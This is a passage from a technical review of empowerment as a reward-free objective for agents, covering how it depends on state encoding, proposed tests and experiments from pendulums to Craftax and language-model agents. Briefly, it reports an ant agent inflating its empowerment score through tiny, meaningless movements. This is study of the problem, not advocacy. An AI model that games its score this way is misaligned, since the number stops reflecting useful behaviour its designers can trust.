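A designer can use the encoding much as another designer would use rewards. In a deterministic world, splitting every outcome that follows a plan into m variants, each of which the agent can bring about at will, raises the plan's final empowerment from log₂ k to

$$\log_2(km) = \log_2 k + \log_2 m.$$

If no other plan leads to those outcomes and they don't affect the starting score, this has the same effect as a bonus of log₂ m, which is 4 bits for sixteen variants.

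Rewards are more flexible, however. A designer can attach a reward to sunshine, which the agent cannot influence, but recording the weather adds nothing to the agent's empowerment, because the encoding can only emphasise control that the agent has. This restricts what a designer can make the agent want, but it still allows the eight switches.

Empowerment can rise when a designer only describes the same world more finely, for example by splitting one state into two that differ only in the position of a useless switch. The value of the best policy does not change if both new states keep the original reward. κ, the chance of completing a given task, does not change if both keep the same goal and constraint values. Heitzig and Potham's measure also stays the same if the list of goals does not change and people pursue them as before.

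| Approach | Where the value judgement enters | Can splitting states alone change the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising reward | The reward function | No, if each part keeps the same reward |
| Completing a given task | The goal and the constraints | No, if each part keeps the same goal and constraint values |
| Maximising empowerment | The state encoding and the horizon | Yes |
| Maximising empowerment gain | The high-level spaces and the horizon | Yes |
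| Goal-directed empowerment | The reward, its weight and the state encoding | Yes |
| Heitzig and Potham's individual power | The list of goals | No, if the goals and behaviour stay the same |
| Representational empowerment | The rule for which libraries count as different, and the operations | Yes, if it splits libraries |

Reward functions and lists of goals can be badly wrong, and lists of goals have a version of the same problem, because splitting one goal into several raises the score. But a critic can find the judgement in them and argue with it. A state encoding also has to support good predictions, and an engineer may add ten levels of body temperature to improve them without realising that this gives the robot a new incentive to control its temperature.

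### Choices that survive re-encoding

Researchers could therefore test what the two sides disagree about. The test has to split and merge states in the agent's description while leaving its body and surroundings unchanged. Renaming the outcomes is not enough, because that changes none of the agent's choices. The test also has to allow for Ringstrom and Schrater's view that different agents, such as a badger and a fish, should value different things and so may choose differently. The same robot, however, should not change its plans because two engineers described it differently.

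Several teams could independently model the same robot in the same surroundings, or several neural networks could learn models of it from different random starting points. Defenders would specify in advance how well a model has to predict the robot's movements, its battery and whatever else they consider part of its structure. The researchers would then compute the plan with the largest empowerment gain for each model that met this standard. If the models led to the same plan despite differing in detail, the robot's structure would determine the choice, as the hierarchical reply claims. If the plans differed, the choice would depend on modelling decisions that the standard left open.

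The constructed example fails this test, but examples that fail it are easy to build. Ringstrom and Schrater's locked-door demonstration does not settle the matter, because it compares single actions with sub-policies without changing the description of the world. Researchers could also test an animal by training it to distinguish eight switches that do nothing, then letting it choose between a room with the switches and an otherwise identical room without them. If it came to prefer the room with the switches once it could tell them apart, that would support empowerment gain as an explanation of behaviour, and would show that the animal's preferences, like the measure, do not depend on content. If it learned to tell the switches apart and still had no preference, something other than the number of outcomes would be determining which distinctions matter to it.

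## What agents driven by empowerment have been found to do

Most experiments with empowerment maximisers test whether an agent with no reward will do something that people recognise as useful, and it often does. This is an easier test than whether the agent's choices stay the same after re-encoding, which most of the experiments do not check. How much the results show depends on what the designers had already decided, especially which variables counted as outcomes and how far ahead the agent looked.

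### The pendulum and its relatives

In Jung and colleagues' best-known experiment, a motor turns a pole about one end. The motor is too weak to lift the pole directly, so it has to swing the pole back and forth to build up energy. The agent senses the pole's angle and speed and chooses among five forces. It follows the greedy rule, with three-step empowerment computed over 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 action sequences. Starting with the pole hanging down, the agent swung it up and kept it balanced. It behaved almost the same as an optimal controller that was explicitly penalised for time spent away from the upright position.

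The same rule kept a simulated bicycle from falling for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. It also made a simulated gymnast swing up on a bar and hold a handstand. The gymnast's two basic actions were too crude to hold the handstand, so the researchers added a third, which ran a conventional controller designed to balance in that position. The agent had to get close to the handstand by itself before this action was useful, but it did not have to discover how to balance.

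These agents received no reward for being upright, but Jung and colleagues used their knowledge of the desired behaviour to tune the empowerment measure. They set the horizon for each system to the shortest one "necessary to achieve the desired effect" and chose the amount of noise by trial and error.

They also tested an empowerment agent that had to learn how the pendulum moves. It settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes, while RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that received an explicit cost, took between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided up the states. RMAX eventually scored somewhat better, at about 78 against 56. Part of the difference in speed comes from how the agents learned rather than from empowerment. The empowerment agent used a smooth statistical model that generalises between nearby states, whereas RMAX had to visit nearly every cell of a grid and learn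 the cost as well.

Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a taxi on a five-by-five grid. The score rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination. These locations match a taxi driver's subgoals. However, the taxi can change only its own position and the passenger's, so any control beyond moving itself has to involve the passenger.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment would not hold the pole at an oblique angle or find an arbitrary goal in a maze. They describe all their control problems as "survival-type" scenarios, in which the agent must avoid states where it loses control. They also argue that an oblique angle is an unnatural target if nothing else is specified. That may be right, but an engineer who wants the pole at such an angle would have to specify that goal.

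### Learning where it is possible to go

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) describes agents that learn their own sets of goals, in several levels. At each level, one part of the agent proposes a box of goals around its current position, and another part learns to reach them. Both parts maximise

$$H(Z \mid s_0) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Z \mid s_0, s_n)\big],$$

which is a lower bound on the mutual information between the goal Z and the final state sₙ. The first term is larger for a bigger box. The second is larger when the agent ends close to the goal it was pursuing. The box therefore grows as the agent's skill improves, and stops growing where the agent cannot go. The next level up uses the goals in this box as its actions.

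The largest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" on an open field. The ant had up to 20 movements to reach a goal at the bottom level, and each of the next two levels could string together up to ten goals from the level below, so a single third-level skill could last up to 2,000 movements (20 × 10 × 10). The researchers then added a fourth level and trained it with a reward for reaching random positions on a field of 800 by 800 units. The four-level agent solved this task, including trips that took more than 13 minutes, and did better than a three-level agent. Three earlier methods of learning skills without reward (DIAYN, DADS and HIDIO) failed on a much smaller field.

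The researchers also compared the large field with the areas in published results, which were 4 by 4 units for DIAYN and 30 by 30 for DADS. The field is 40,000 times as large as DIAYN's area, but the comparison is rough. In the large field the agent could stop within 9.6 units of its goal, and DIAYN's entire area would fit within that margin.

The method requires a known model of how the world responds to actions. It also spreads the goals uniformly over a box, so it cannot handle a maze, where reachable and unreachable places are mixed. The researchers restricted the goals to positions of the ant's torso and then tested the ant on reaching positions, so they had decided in advance what was worth controlling. Within its box, the agent had no reason to prefer one position to another until the fourth level received a reward.

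All the levels use the same kind of state, whereas Ringstrom and Schrater's model links different spaces for thirst and keys. The results support using hierarchy to extend an agent's reach, but they do not show whether hierarchy gives the agent different kinds of task.

### Gathering control and spending it

Ji and colleagues applied empowerment to much larger worlds. They call the channel capacity *potential empowerment* and estimate it from below using *effective empowerment*, which leaves out the maximization.

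Their agent draws a random label z and follows a policy, or "skill", that depends on the label. A classifier then tries to identify the label from the state s₀ where the skill began and a later state s₊. The skill's reward is based on

$$\log \frac{q(z \mid s_0, s_+)}{p(z)},$$

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label and q is the probability the classifier gives it after seeing the two states. With eight equally likely labels and a classifier that is always right, the value would be log₂ 8, or 3 bits. (The labels in the experiments are continuous.) Averaging over labels gives an estimate of how much control the agent has from s₀, and a second policy learns to seek states where this estimate is high.

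Each episode has two stages. The seeking policy runs for 100 steps, and then a randomly drawn skill takes over, for 300 steps in the robot worlds and up to 900 in a game. Ji and colleagues describe this as gathering empowerment and then spending it. The schedule, not the objective, stops the agent from seeking options indefinitely. The agent also draws its skill at random instead of choosing how to use the control it has gathered.

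The table shows what the agents did in four settings. They could observe everything relevant to their movements, but the classifier could use only the variables in the second column.

| Setting | Variables that count | Seeking policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42, including the joints and a ball | Goes to the centre of the arena | Walk away in different directions |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | Goes to the ball | Kick and dribble the ball in different directions |
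| BuilderBench | The positions of three cubes | Moves a gripper behind the cubes | Knock the cubes in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | Twelve features of the inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

The two ant experiments come closest to a test of re-encoding, since they use the same body and arena. Changing which variables count made the agent play with a ball instead of walking about. The effect on where the agent chose to go is less clear, because the ball started at the centre in AntSoccer and 1.5 metres past it in Ant, so both seeking policies had nearly the same destination. A defender of the hierarchical reply could also object that the ball's position alone describes the ant's situation poorly, so this encoding would not meet the standard of accurate prediction.

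For comparison, Ji and colleagues ran two earlier methods of maximising empowerment, VIM and LatentGCE, in the three robot settings. Agents trained with either method barely moved in Ant and did not go to the ball consistently in AntSoccer. When the LatentGCE agent did kick the ball, it sent the ball into a corner, where the agent should have less control over it. The researchers had to write much of the code for these methods because no full public version was available, so it is somewhat uncertain how well the methods could have done.

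### Tools and houses in a survival game

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a game in which a character gathers resources, makes tools and fights off enemies. The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and has 17 actions. After a billion steps of training, it regularly unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements in a run. Ji and colleagues cite about 5.5 achievements as the best published result for exploration without a reward after the same amount of training. Early on, their agent learned to wall itself in with plants and crafting tables when enemies were near. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting, so survival alone does not explain why the first agent made tools.

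This is the best evidence so far that an agent can find useful things to do without a reward. But the researchers chose the inventory as the thing to control, and many of the achievements consist of collecting or making items that go into it. They also excluded health, hunger and thirst in advance, because an agent that sought precise control over them might learn harmful skills, such as lowering its own health.

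Achievements and empowerment did not always rise together. A variant of the method that omitted a term discouraging exploration unlocked the most achievements, more than nine. Without that term, however, its values no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. Some of the success in the game may therefore come from how the method explores rather than from pursuing high empowerment.

The Ant setting had the opposite problem, with high scores and little useful behaviour. A more flexible classifier raised the estimated empowerment, but the ant covered less ground and ended further from the centre. This happened because a robot can transmit a lot of information through tiny movements if the classifier learns to tell them apart. Ji and colleagues limited this by restricting the form of the classifier and adding noise to its input states, so that only larger differences counted. They also judged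 the agents by outside measures, such as the distance to the ball, because a high score did not guarantee meaningful behaviour.

### Several agents at once

An agent's control also depends on what others do. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everyone else's actions as noise. In one dimension, their measure reduces to

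$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N + J}\right),$$

where S is the strength of the agent's own effect on what it senses, N is the sensor noise and J is the interference from others. If S is 15 and N is 1, an agent without interference has 2 bits. Interference of 4 reduces this to 1 bit. An agent can therefore gain either by strengthening its own effect or by weakening the effect of others.

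In the first experiment, two agents each controlled a pendulum, and an elastic tendon linked the pendulums. Each agent set the torque at its own hinge, sensed its own angle and tried to maximise its own empowerment. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When they were about equally strong, both could reach the upright position, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. In a further experiment, one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own. The agent it helped could then swing upright at torques too low for it to do so when each agent maximised its own empowerment.

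The other experiment used a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were going. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, the whole flock soon moved in one direction, and individual agents lost most of their control over their headings. When each agent also steered to maximise control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. When 100 agents instead maximised the empowerment of one leader, the leader moved against the rest of the flock while the others aligned with each other.

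These patterns show that empowerment can organise a group, but the study does not measure whether they are useful. Shah and colleagues suggest that highly empowered groups may be especially easy to steer towards an external goal, and they leave combining empowerment with task rewards to later work. They also stress that the behaviour depends heavily on the sensor. In an earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach stayed together and moved in the same direction. That model also used different actions and a different method of calculation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensor.

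### Measuring language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) measure empowerment without asking any agent to maximise it. They propose this measurement as a way to assess what language-model agents can do without designing a separate test for every ability. Their method converts the text of each situation and action into a list of numbers, then applies Myers and colleagues' technique for estimating effective empowerment.

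They checked the estimates in two text-based games small enough to calculate empowerment directly. In one, GPT-4o mini moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes in it. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi with four disks and three rods, which has 81 configurations. Over 800 runs, the estimates closely matched the direct calculation. The estimates also ranked situations sensibly. An agent shut in by fixed boxes, with only two squares to move between, scored very low, and one that could push the boxes scored higher. In the Tower of Hanoi, configurations with the disks spread out scored higher than those with all the disks on one rod, where only two moves are legal.

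Song and colleagues report that estimated empowerment correlates strongly with average task performance in the games and in WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. This correlation supports using estimated empowerment as a rough indicator of ability. It is not evidence that tasks emerge from empowerment, because in the games the researchers gave the agents their goals in the prompt.

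They also picked those goals at random from all the free squares or all 81 configurations. Myers and colleagues' guarantee that empowerment gives a lower bound on reward assumes that goals are evenly spread in this way, so one would expect a correlation here. Part of the correlation also reflects the environment, since adding boxes or disks lowered both the agents' empowerment and their rewards.

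An agent that always heads for the same goal square, and always takes the same best step from any given position, scores zero even though it succeeds every time. The measure depends on variety in what the agent does, which in these games came largely from the different goals the researchers assigned.

### Testing with useless things to control

None of these five studies deliberately adds something that is easy to control but useless and then tests whether the agent ignores it. The ant's small movements come closest, but they were an unwanted side effect that the researchers suppressed. The earlier key-and-door simulation had no such distractors either, and in the simulation with 50,000 states, every outcome was a possible goal.

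Crafter would suit such a test. Researchers could put a panel of switches in a cave, record the switch settings alongside the inventory, and compare the number of achievements with and without the panel. Eight switches have 2⁸ = 256 settings, so an agent with enough time to set them all would have 8 bits of control over the panel. If the agent still gathered wood and made tools, that would suggest that useful things offer enough further possibilities to outweigh the panel. If it stayed in the cave setting switches, its success in the ordinary game would owe much to the designers having made most things in the game useful.

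The panel would have to be in a particular place. If the agent could set the switches anywhere, without giving up any other control, the switches would add the same 8 bits to every state and leave the ranking of states unchanged. This may partly explain why the ant went to the centre of the arena even when all its joints counted, since it could move its joints almost anywhere. Its skills could still involve wasted effort on a portable distraction, so a full test would look separately at where the agent goes and what it does there.
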